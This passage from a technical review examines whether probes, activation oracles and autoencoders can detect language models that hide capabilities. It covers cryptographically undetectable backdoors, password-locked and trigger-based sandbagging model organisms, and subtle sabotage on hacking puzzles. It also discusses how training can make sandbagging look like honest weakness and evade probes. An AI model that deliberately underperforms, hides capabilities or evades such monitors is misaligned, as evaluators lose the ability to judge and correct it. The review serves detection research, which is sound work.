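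Other results suggest that a careful developer could bring the two models' activations closer to matching. Haselhorst and colleagues expect their method to help little in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning. In the study of narrow fine-tuning, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

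### Networks designed to be indistinguishable

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an analyst who can read all of a network's weights. The same limit applies to activations, because anyone with the weights can compute them. If the analyst can't detect the backdoor from the weights, they also can't detect it from the activations on any prompts they choose without knowing the backdoor's secret.

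*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that no efficient analyst can distinguish certain backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, even with all the weights and the training data. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. If the analyst can only submit inputs and read outputs, a similar result holds for any model, under the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

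"Efficient" means that the analyst's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. These results show that telling two populations apart can be impractical even when the data processing inequality allows it. They do not imply that TV is small, because an analyst with unlimited time might still succeed.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that TV is small for another class of networks. The TV between the weights of backdoored and honestly trained networks is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. No analyst can beat this limit, however much computing power they have, and the proof does not depend on unproven assumptions. The proof does require the first layer to be a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers, the inputs to be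 whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but only if the developer also obfuscates the honest models, scrambling their code so that nobody can read how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

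### Whether the theorems apply to hidden skills

The backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues lets its owner change a classifier's decision by slightly altering the input. The one by Bogdanov and colleagues lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. These backdoors don't hide a skill like solving hacking puzzles, and whether similar results hold for a language model's hidden capabilities is an open question.

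The result by Bogdanov and colleagues does not fully apply to hidden capabilities. Honest networks of their type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, and the owner of a backdoored network has the advantage of knowing where to find them. A capability, by contrast, is something that a model's weights either can or cannot produce with the stated help. If every model in one population has the capability and no model in the other does, the TV between their weights is 1, because having the capability has probability 1 in the first population and 0 in the second. The exception is when the stated help includes a secret such as a password, because the weights alone may not determine what the model can do with it. Even when the TV between weights is 1, the TV between activations recorded on ordinary test prompts could be small, and an efficient analyst might be unable to find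 the capability in the weights.

Ordinary training may also be unable to hide a trigger this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Training such a model teaches it which prompts set off the backdoor, so anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples is therefore too hard to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success in installing it and the defender's success in reconstructing it rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

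This gives evaluators limited reassurance, because they usually have no examples of the trigger. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

When an evaluator already has a suspicious prompt, a trigger's rarity can help them recognize it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no. The attacker receives a random trigger input and must change the function's answer on it while changing its answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost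 every time if $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the allowed functions are. This defender uses the function's answers on random inputs, nearly all of which are unaltered, to predict the original answer on the suspicious input. If the actual answer is different, the input is probably the trigger. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, though, no efficient defender can do this for every function that a circuit of polynomial size can compute.

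## Why can processing activations help, if it cannot add information?

Processing activations can help real judges because they perform worse than the best possible judge, and the data processing inequality rules out improvement only for the best possible one. Cleaning up a recording, or keeping only part of it, can make its information easier for a simple probe to use or easier to learn from a few examples. Processing can also mislead, because probes and language models add information from their own training, which an evaluator may mistake for information from the activations.

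### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues measure how much a recording tells someone who is restricted to certain methods. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), they start from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ takes the activations $X$ and gives a probability to each possible answer $\theta$, here "concealing" or "incapable". The family must also allow a predictor to ignore the activations, written $f[\varnothing]$. If a predictor gives the true answer probability $q$, its penalty is $-\log_2 q$, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and large for a confident mistake. Usable information is the amount by which the activations lower the smallest achievable average penalty:

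$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to\theta)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](\theta)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](\theta)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it can be much lower. In the earlier example, two numbers have matching signs in concealing models and opposite signs in incapable ones. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the two numbers together determine which kind of model it is. But neither number is informative alone, and the linear probe with the lowest average penalty always gives both answers a probability of 50%, so the usable information is zero. A linear rule can still label 75% of cases correctly, but its mistakes incur large penalties if it states its answers with confidence. If we first multiply the two numbers, a linear probe can use the full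 bit.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with a text encrypted using RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with any label we might want to predict, such as the topic. Decryption leaves this mutual information unchanged, but it raises the usable information from almost none to plenty for a reader limited to ordinary language processing.

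Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. The inequality itself still holds for mutual information and TV, but usable information is a different quantity and need not obey it. In a blog post, Nottingham objects that such examples ignore the work of finding the processing step, which may have required a lot of other data. The objection matters less for RSA, where the public key determines the private key, so finding the private key takes only computation. It does apply to most of the processing that evaluators use on activations, because they learn that processing from data.

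### Learning from few examples

Processing can also help an evaluator fit a predictor after choosing the right kind. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study two equally common classes whose readings are lists of $d$ numbers. Each class follows a $d$-dimensional bell curve with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging $N$ labelled examples from that class, then assigns a new reading to the class with the nearer estimated centre. As $N$ grows, it approaches the best possible classifier.

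The processing step is a projection that shrinks each reading from $d$ numbers to $k$ while keeping the full distance between the two centres. It discards only directions in which the classes do not differ. Those directions tell the best possible classifier nothing, but they hurt a classifier that has to estimate the centres, because each one adds some estimation error. With $S=\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ measuring how well separated the classes are, the error rate before the projection is approximately

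$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $z$. After the projection, $k$ replaces $d$. Since $k$ is smaller, the formula gives a lower error rate for every finite $N$. The table shows its values for $d=2{,}000$, $k=1{,}000$ and $S=0.5625$.

| Labelled examples, both classes | Error on raw readings | Error after projection | Relative reduction |
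|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43.1% | 40.6% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 32.6% | 29.3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 26.0% | 24.5% | 6% |
| 200,000 | 22.9% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0% |

The last row is the minimum error that TV allows, and the projection doesn't lower it. The gain is also zero with no training examples, when both classifiers guess, so it peaks in between. The theorem compares two approximations, whose errors shrink only as $1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt k$, but Turgeman and Tirer's simulations with these dimensions closely matched the formula. Under some extra conditions, they also prove a gain when the training set has fewer examples of one class. In experiments with noisy photographs, cleaning up the images before training a neural network on them gave a gain that rose and then fell in the same way.

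The projection has to preserve the direction of $\mu$, so it needs information from somewhere. Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn it from unlabelled readings. Similarly, they trained the network that cleaned the photographs on 15,000 clean, unlabelled images that the classifier never saw.

Evaluators looking for concealment usually have few labelled examples, because each independent example is a whole model already known to be concealing capabilities or not. Unlabelled activations are easy to collect, so a sparse autoencoder trained on millions of them could help a probe that has only a few labelled models to learn from. But the theorem's setting is unusually favourable, because the direction that separates the classes is the only one along which unlabelled readings vary more than the rest. In a language model, activations vary mostly with the content of the prompt, so a projection that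 keeps the directions of greatest variation might discard a faint trace of concealment.

### Probes that succeed on random networks

A probe can also appear to find something that the network never learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests this with BERT, an early language model. At every layer, linear probes trained on BERT's activations did much better than guessing at telling whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers 100 times and trained new probes on each random network. The probe on the real BERT was not significantly better than the probes on the random networks at any layer.

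Random networks pass this test because they still turn different words into different vectors, so their activations keep information that was already in the text. A probe trained on labelled examples can then learn which vectors come with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

More flexible methods can be even more misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) looked for ways to translate a network's activations into the steps of a chosen algorithm. It tested each translation by copying part of the activations from one input into the run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test alters the run instead of only reading from it, but it has the same problem. The models had to complete sentences with the recipient's name, as when Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi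 gives it to someone. With a flexible enough translation, the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model. An evaluator who took a good match from such a flexible translation as evidence of a hidden capability would conclude that almost any network had one.

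### Language models that describe activations

The most flexible readouts are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, which Anthropic calls activation oracles in its version. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model, and researchers add the recorded activations to its first layer at placeholder tokens. They train it on questions with known answers, such as which instructions the target had received or what text came just before the recorded token. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, which included finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at without ever outputting. Anthropic also warns that an oracle might be too expressive. For example, if the target's activations represent several clues that a user is Irish but not that conclusion, the oracle might infer it and report it as the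 target's.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) examined two describers. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a language model without further training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer. Li and colleagues took questions that earlier work had used to test such methods, about facts like the currency of the United States, and gave them to a model that received the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only model answered 64% correctly on average, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it scored higher than both.

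They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method did at least as well as LIT in four of the six question categories. A describer could therefore pass these tests by working out what the prompt was and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one six attributes, such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the attributes matched the stereotypes associated with each person's name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the new biographies, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and the describers' answers matched the original stereotypes better than they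 matched what the target had learned. When the names and attributes were all made-up words, both describers scored zero on everything.

The zero scores are weaker evidence than they look because, although the target had learned the facts, a fact stored in a model's weights might not appear in its activations on a given prompt. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, even a probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 25%.

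In a more informative test, Li and colleagues did the opposite and taught the made-up facts to the describer but not to the target. LIT then averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, compared with 24% and 35% when both models had learned the facts. They argue that a faithful describer would have scored zero, but with so few answers it could have guessed some correctly. Still, whether the target knew the facts made no visible difference to the scores.

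A description of an activation can also be informative even when it contains false claims. Natural language autoencoders train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make rebuilding easier. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four of these autoencoders released by Anthropic, including one for Llama-3.3-70B, the network behind Beren and Cedar. From the description alone, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one text gave a man's surname as Grizzell, but the description gave it as Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. Two of those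 resemble the real name, so they may have helped to rebuild the activation despite being wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar split. A score based on these descriptions ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true account above fluent accounts that described the same activation but included a few false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

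### Why none of this breaks the theorem

Labels and a describer's training are extra inputs, but the inequality holds however a readout was trained. The output may contain facts that aren't in the activations, but it can't differ more between concealing and incapable models than the activations do. For example, if a program always prints "this model is hiding its hacking skills", that statement doesn't come from the activations, and the TV of the program's output is zero because the output is the same for both kinds of model.

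Cedar, the model that miscounted trombones unless it had a password, shows how this could mislead an evaluator. A describer might recover the list of instruments from Cedar's activations, count the trombones itself, and report that Cedar knows the answer is 11. That would be true, but the describer might report the same about the small model that Cedar imitates, which can't count the trombones. The report would be evidence of concealment only if the describer produced it more often for concealing models than for incapable ones.

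### Controls that separate the sources

Researchers can check where a readout's success comes from by removing one source at a time.

| Control | What success beyond the control suggests |
|---|---|
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | The probe is not merely fitting noise |
| Give the network random weights | The result depends on what the network learned |
| Give the describer the prompt but no activations | The activations add something to the prompt |
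| Replace the description with one of a similar input | The description is specific to this recording |
| Teach the describer and the target different facts | The reported facts come from the target |

Most of these take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends counting how many of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the real one, adding 1, and dividing by $B+1$ to get a p-value. With 20 random networks, the p-value is below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the real one.

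*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used activations from a random network instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and subtracting it does not cleanly isolate what the probe contributed.

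Shuffling labels within groups can rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between the activations and the labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in ROC area for one model and 0.26 for the other.

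### From the actual readout to the ceiling

A readout's accuracy can fall short of the ceiling for two reasons. It may be worse than the best readout the evaluator could feasibly build, and that readout may itself be worse than the ceiling set by TV:

$$\text{actual accuracy}\;\le\;\text{best feasible accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

Better methods can narrow the gap between the actual readout and the best feasible one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested whether four oracles could identify a target's secret word. All four were more accurate when they scored each word on a list of candidates than when they answered freely, but scoring requires the evaluator to list the candidates in advance. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report a concept even though another readout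 can find it in the same activations, so an evaluator who relied only on such an oracle would miss the concept.

For a limited family of predictors, the evaluator can even estimate how much is left to find. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information measured on $n$ independent examples is close to its true value, with an error of at most a term for the complexity of the family plus

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

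Here $B$ limits the magnitude of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. If predictions stay between 1% and 99%, this term at 95% confidence is about 0.36 bits for 10,000 examples and about 11 bits for 10 examples. An 11-bit term makes the bound useless, because there is at most 1 bit to find. Each example has to be a separate model, and evaluators usually have closer to 10 models than 10,000.

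No such estimate covers the gap between the best feasible readout and the ceiling, because that gap depends on predictors outside the family. In the encrypted-text example, every feasible readout could fail even though the ceiling is 100%, and the cryptographic backdoors described earlier show that someone can deliberately build a network where this happens. If every readout an evaluator tries fails, the activations may contain no information that separates the two kinds of model, or they may contain it in a form that nobody can yet read.

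## What have readouts of activations found in models that hold back?

Readouts can often recover the answer a model is hiding on a multiple-choice question, at least when the researcher has honest answers from the same model to learn from. They have been much less useful for judging whether an unfamiliar model is sandbagging. In a blind exercise with five models, a team with probes, transcripts and prompts classified only one correctly.

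### Reading the answer a model hides

The Concealed Information Test is a forensic method for checking whether a suspect knows a detail of a crime. The examiner mentions the real detail among several plausible decoys and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to activations. Its method, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), estimates which answer option a model recognises as correct, even if the model chooses another.

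PIR starts from a set $\mathcal{K}$ of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right when nothing makes it hold back. For each question $q$ with $k_q$ options, the researcher records the activation vector $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. They take the vector for the correct option, $c(q)$, subtract the average vector for the wrong options, and average the result over all the questions:

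$$w=\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal K}\Big(x_{q,c(q)}-\frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\ne c(q)}x_{q,j}\Big).$$

The vector $w$ points from wrong options towards right ones. To score an option in a new question, PIR multiplies each number in the option's vector by the matching number in $w$ and adds up the products. If $w$ were (2, −1), an option with the vector (3, 1) would score 5 and one with (1, 2) would score 0. The option with the highest score is PIR's estimate of the answer the model recognises.

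Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. PIR identified the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. On questions the models didn't know, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40. It needed few examples, reaching 0.82 on Gemma-2-9B with ten known questions. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of examples. In that model, accuracy peaked at 0.85 at layer 24 of 43 and was near the level for unknown questions in the early and late layers, so an evaluator who recorded only the last layer would have found little.

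A probe can also find the right answer by a shortcut. If a question has only two options and the model is lying, the right answer is the one the model didn't give. A probe on two-option questions scored 0.985 this way, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. PIR passed the same test.

Dingeto also tested whether the model uses this direction. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations at a wrong option's tokens made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This suggests that $w$ captures something that affects the model's choice, although the experiment isn't a readout because it changes the activations. The effect is modest, and Dingeto does not claim that the model needs this direction to answer.

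An evaluator who sees a wrong answer wants to know whether the model hid the right one or never knew it. For this, Dingeto takes the highest score of any option and subtracts the score of the option that the model chose, $\hat y$:

$$D=\max_j r_j-r_{\hat y}.$$

$D$ is zero if the model chose the option with the highest score, and large if one option scores far above the one it chose. Dingeto learned the direction for this detector from the base model, which is the network before it was trained to sandbag. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating hidden answers from unknown ones in three model organisms. Dingeto made the first, which answers wrongly unless its prompt contains a trigger. Other researchers made the second and third. The third had gone through circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's processing on chosen material.

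| Model organism | PIR | Text of the options only | Output probabilities only | PIR and output together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | – |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

PIR was clearly ahead of the output probabilities on the first model, slightly ahead on the second and about level on the third. The second and third models tended to give their wrong answers with low confidence, which shows in the output probabilities. In a separate experiment with a prompted model, the output-based detector's area fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's wrong answers became more confident, while the internal detector's area stayed near 0.95. Activations therefore seem to add most when a model lies confidently, although Dingeto tested this on only one model.

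These areas also put a lower bound on the ceiling set by the data processing inequality. Solving the earlier bound on the ROC area for TV gives $\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{area})}$. For the password-locked model, TV between recordings for hidden and unknown answers is at least 0.53, so the best possible detector would be wrong at most 23% of the time if both kinds were equally common. For the trigger-based model, TV is at least 0.25 and the error is at most 38%.

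But the two populations here are sets of questions put to one model. A detector that separates questions whose answers a model is hiding from questions it doesn't know may still be unable to separate concealing models from incapable ones. An evaluator could average $D$ over a whole test, but would need to know what average to expect from an honest but weak model, and Dingeto did not measure how much that average varies between models. Dingeto also counted a question as known only if the base model answered it correctly for every rotation of the options, and this strict filter affected the detector's results.

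The need for a base model is a bigger restriction. An evaluator who has one can test it directly, and its score will show what the network could do before the later training. The detector is more useful for finding out whether the later training removed the capability or only hid it. Dingeto also reports that PIR can fail on a model trained to evade it.

### From prompted to trained sandbagging

Sandbagging is easier to detect when it comes from an instruction in the prompt. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney) reports experiments that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2025 with the kind of honesty probe described earlier, trained on a model pretending to be honest or dishonest. The Institute first told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to underperform on mostly multiple-choice tests. The probe detected the sandbagging very well, while a second language model that read the transcripts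 did worse as the tests got harder.

The researchers then tested Llama-3.3-70B on the hacking puzzles of Intercode CTF. When instructed to do badly, the model scored 26% instead of 46%. Sometimes the sabotage was obvious, as when the model submitted "Fake flag", but usually it was subtler. For example, the model would write an arbitrary string to a file, read the file later and submit the string as its answer. The probe separated these transcripts from ordinary ones with a ROC area of 0.97 or 0.99, depending on how the researchers combined its scores for individual tokens. The language model that read the transcripts reached 0.74.

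Even when a probe has a high area under the ROC curve, an evaluator still has to choose a threshold. A threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat conversations caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging transcripts (88%) and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. With so few sandbagging transcripts, the true detection rate could be quite different. The right threshold can also differ between models. On multiple-choice questions, the probe separated the two conditions perfectly in both the 8B and the 70B model, but in the 70B model the scores were closer together and had shifted, so a threshold of zero no longer separated them. The probe also responded to language associated with being incorrect, such as a mention of a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted".

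The comparison with the transcript reader was somewhat unfair, because the researchers hid the instruction to sandbag from that reader. The probe still had access to information about the instruction, since a language model carries information from its instructions into the activations of later tokens. Someone who read Bloom and Cooney's post objected that the probe might therefore be detecting the instruction itself, and not any reasoning about how to underperform. Bloom thought the probe was more likely to track something like lying or wrongness, but agreed that the evidence for this wasn't strong. If the objection is right, the result provides little evidence about a model whose tendency to sandbag is in its weights, since there would be no instruction to detect.

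The Institute also tested four models trained to sandbag. Two learned from transcripts of prompted sandbagging and two from the ordinary answers of a much weaker model. Within each pair, one sandbagged only when it saw a trigger, and the other sandbagged unless it saw a password. The probe still worked well on the trigger-based model trained on prompted sandbagging, but it did worse on the other three.

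Bloom and Cooney suggest a reason. A model that is sabotaging itself sometimes reaches the right answer, writes "Oh wait" and then argues for a wrong one. A weak model almost never does this. Training on the self-sabotaging model's transcripts may therefore teach a model to activate whatever the probe detects, while training on the weak model's transcripts teaches it to make mistakes that look honest. Dingeto's results fit this pattern. PIR recovered the hidden answer with 0.85 accuracy in the trigger-based model but 0.63 in a version that imitated a weaker model.

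### Judging whole models

Taylor and colleagues tested probes in a more realistic setting, an auditing game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Cedar sandbagged on many tests and Oak only on Intercode CTF. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, although Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages.

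The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes, and 80 more for a second phase, in which it could also train the models. It didn't know how the red team had made the models, couldn't compare them with each other, and had one harmless reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every harmless one at most 50%, with convincing evidence. The table shows the probabilities it gave.

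| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team was right only about Oak, and it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning, but that doesn't explain why it gave the lowest one to a sandbagging model. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on Intercode CTF, which it was, but a higher probability, 92%, that it was sandbagging on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which it wasn't.

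Most of these mistakes came from transcripts and prompts. Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. The team had expected the models to be more capable than the reference, so ordinary weakness looked deliberate. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts noted that Baobab scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and suggested that it had aimed for 50% to avoid attention. Changing the prompt also misled the team, because many prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones, raised the scores of harmless models at least as much as those of sandbagging models, and Cedar gained less than Yew did.

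The honesty probes did better. Their scores were higher on Cedar than on the reference model across many tests, and no other model had such consistently high scores. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when it received its password. The scores fell even when the researchers compared only correct answers or only incorrect ones, so they did not just reflect mistakes. Tic-tac-toe was an odd exception, where scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

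The blue team had this evidence about Cedar during the game but didn't trust it. Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating the answer options also produced high probe scores, and Oak had the same habits. The team could see the cause but couldn't correct for it. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set. The probe didn't help with Oak, since its scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. The team told Oak to underperform, saw that the scores didn't rise, concluded that this probe was unreliable, and stopped using it.

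More specialised readouts might not have changed the result. After the game, the researchers trained probes on transcripts of the reference model sandbagging when instructed to. The probes gave Cedar higher scores on Intercode CTF and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was also sandbagging, and they missed Oak's sandbagging. Sparse autoencoders found some suspicious components in both sandbagging models, such as one that seemed to respond to the assistant acknowledging that it might be wrong. But the strongest component in the unaltered Llama-3.3-70B on these tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An evaluator who saw that in an unfamiliar model might well have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging.

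### Why training also raised the scores of harmless models

Training helped the blue team much more. In the second phase, it took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, trained a suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best on the test. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and they rose most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most. The team caught Cedar this way, but it ran out of time before it could run the same training for Oak on Intercode CTF, where the researchers later found a gain of about 35 percentage points.

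Training also improved harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging there. The reference model gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, and training it on a demonstration of a coding task produced the same gain. Code can't have taught it the answers to reasoning questions, so the training probably improved something more general, such as how it approached a task or presented an answer. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Keeping only the best version also tends to inflate the gain, since some versions will score higher by chance.

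The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of how much a model had been hiding. Oak's password raised its Intercode CTF score by 13 points, far less than the 35 points from training. The blue team also couldn't rely on gains that carried over to other tests. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but the reference model also improved on tests it hadn't trained on, and Oak's hacking score didn't improve after training on other tasks.

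The exercise can't give reliable error rates because it involved only one blue team and the two sandbagging models came from the same original network. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against methods that use activations. The probes might have done worse without this rule.

### What activations add to a model's answers and explanations

The blue team already had transcripts, so its probes were useful only if they revealed something that the transcripts did not. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of added value. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each according to its own secret rule. Each input had ten fields, such as the car's colour and horsepower, and each rule depended on one to four of them. They also trained a third of the models to explain their real rule and another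 third to give a false explanation based on other fields. The rest received no training in explaining themselves.

An AI agent saw a model's decisions on ten inputs and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a tool can help. Let $D$ be the observed inputs and decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Write $a_0$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that does not see the tool's output, and $a_1$ for the accuracy of the best one that does. The gain $a_1-a_0$ can't be negative, since a predictor is free to ignore the tool, and it can't exceed a ceiling:

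$$a_1-a_0\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The numerator is the information that the tool's output gives about the decision to someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. It uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as about 0.69. The bound holds because $W$ can improve a prediction only by changing the probability of "yes". The average size of that change is a total variation distance, which a standard inequality limits in terms of mutual information. If the tool provides 0.014 bits, the best accuracy can rise by at most 7 percentage points. If it provides no new information, the best accuracy stays the same, even if the tool's output looks detailed.

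A real agent can gain more than this, because it isn't the best possible predictor. The table shows the average accuracy of several agents.

| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
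| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder components | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the model gave a true explanation, asking it worked best. When the explanation was absent or false, the two gradient-based tools helped by about 3 to 5 points. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into scores for possible next tokens, made almost no difference. A program with no access to the model's internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% just by assuming that the rule was a decision tree and taking a vote among the trees that fitted the ten decisions. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as the best tool.

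Zhong and colleagues also examined what explained the variation in the tools' scores. Whether a field was part of the rule explained more than half of the variation for relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens, where 47% depended on which field it was. The activations represented the car's colour whether or not colour affected the decision, so the agent could learn little about the rule from finding colour in them.

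A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Calculating it takes the network's weights as well as the recorded activations, so it isn't strictly a readout. The tools that helped therefore used information about how the model would behave on slightly different inputs. This doesn't prove that activations alone are useless for the task, and a hidden rule in a small model differs from a hidden capability in a large one. But the models in this experiment had a simple rule and clearly labelled inputs, which should have made the task easier.

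### When a readout finds nothing in an unlearned model

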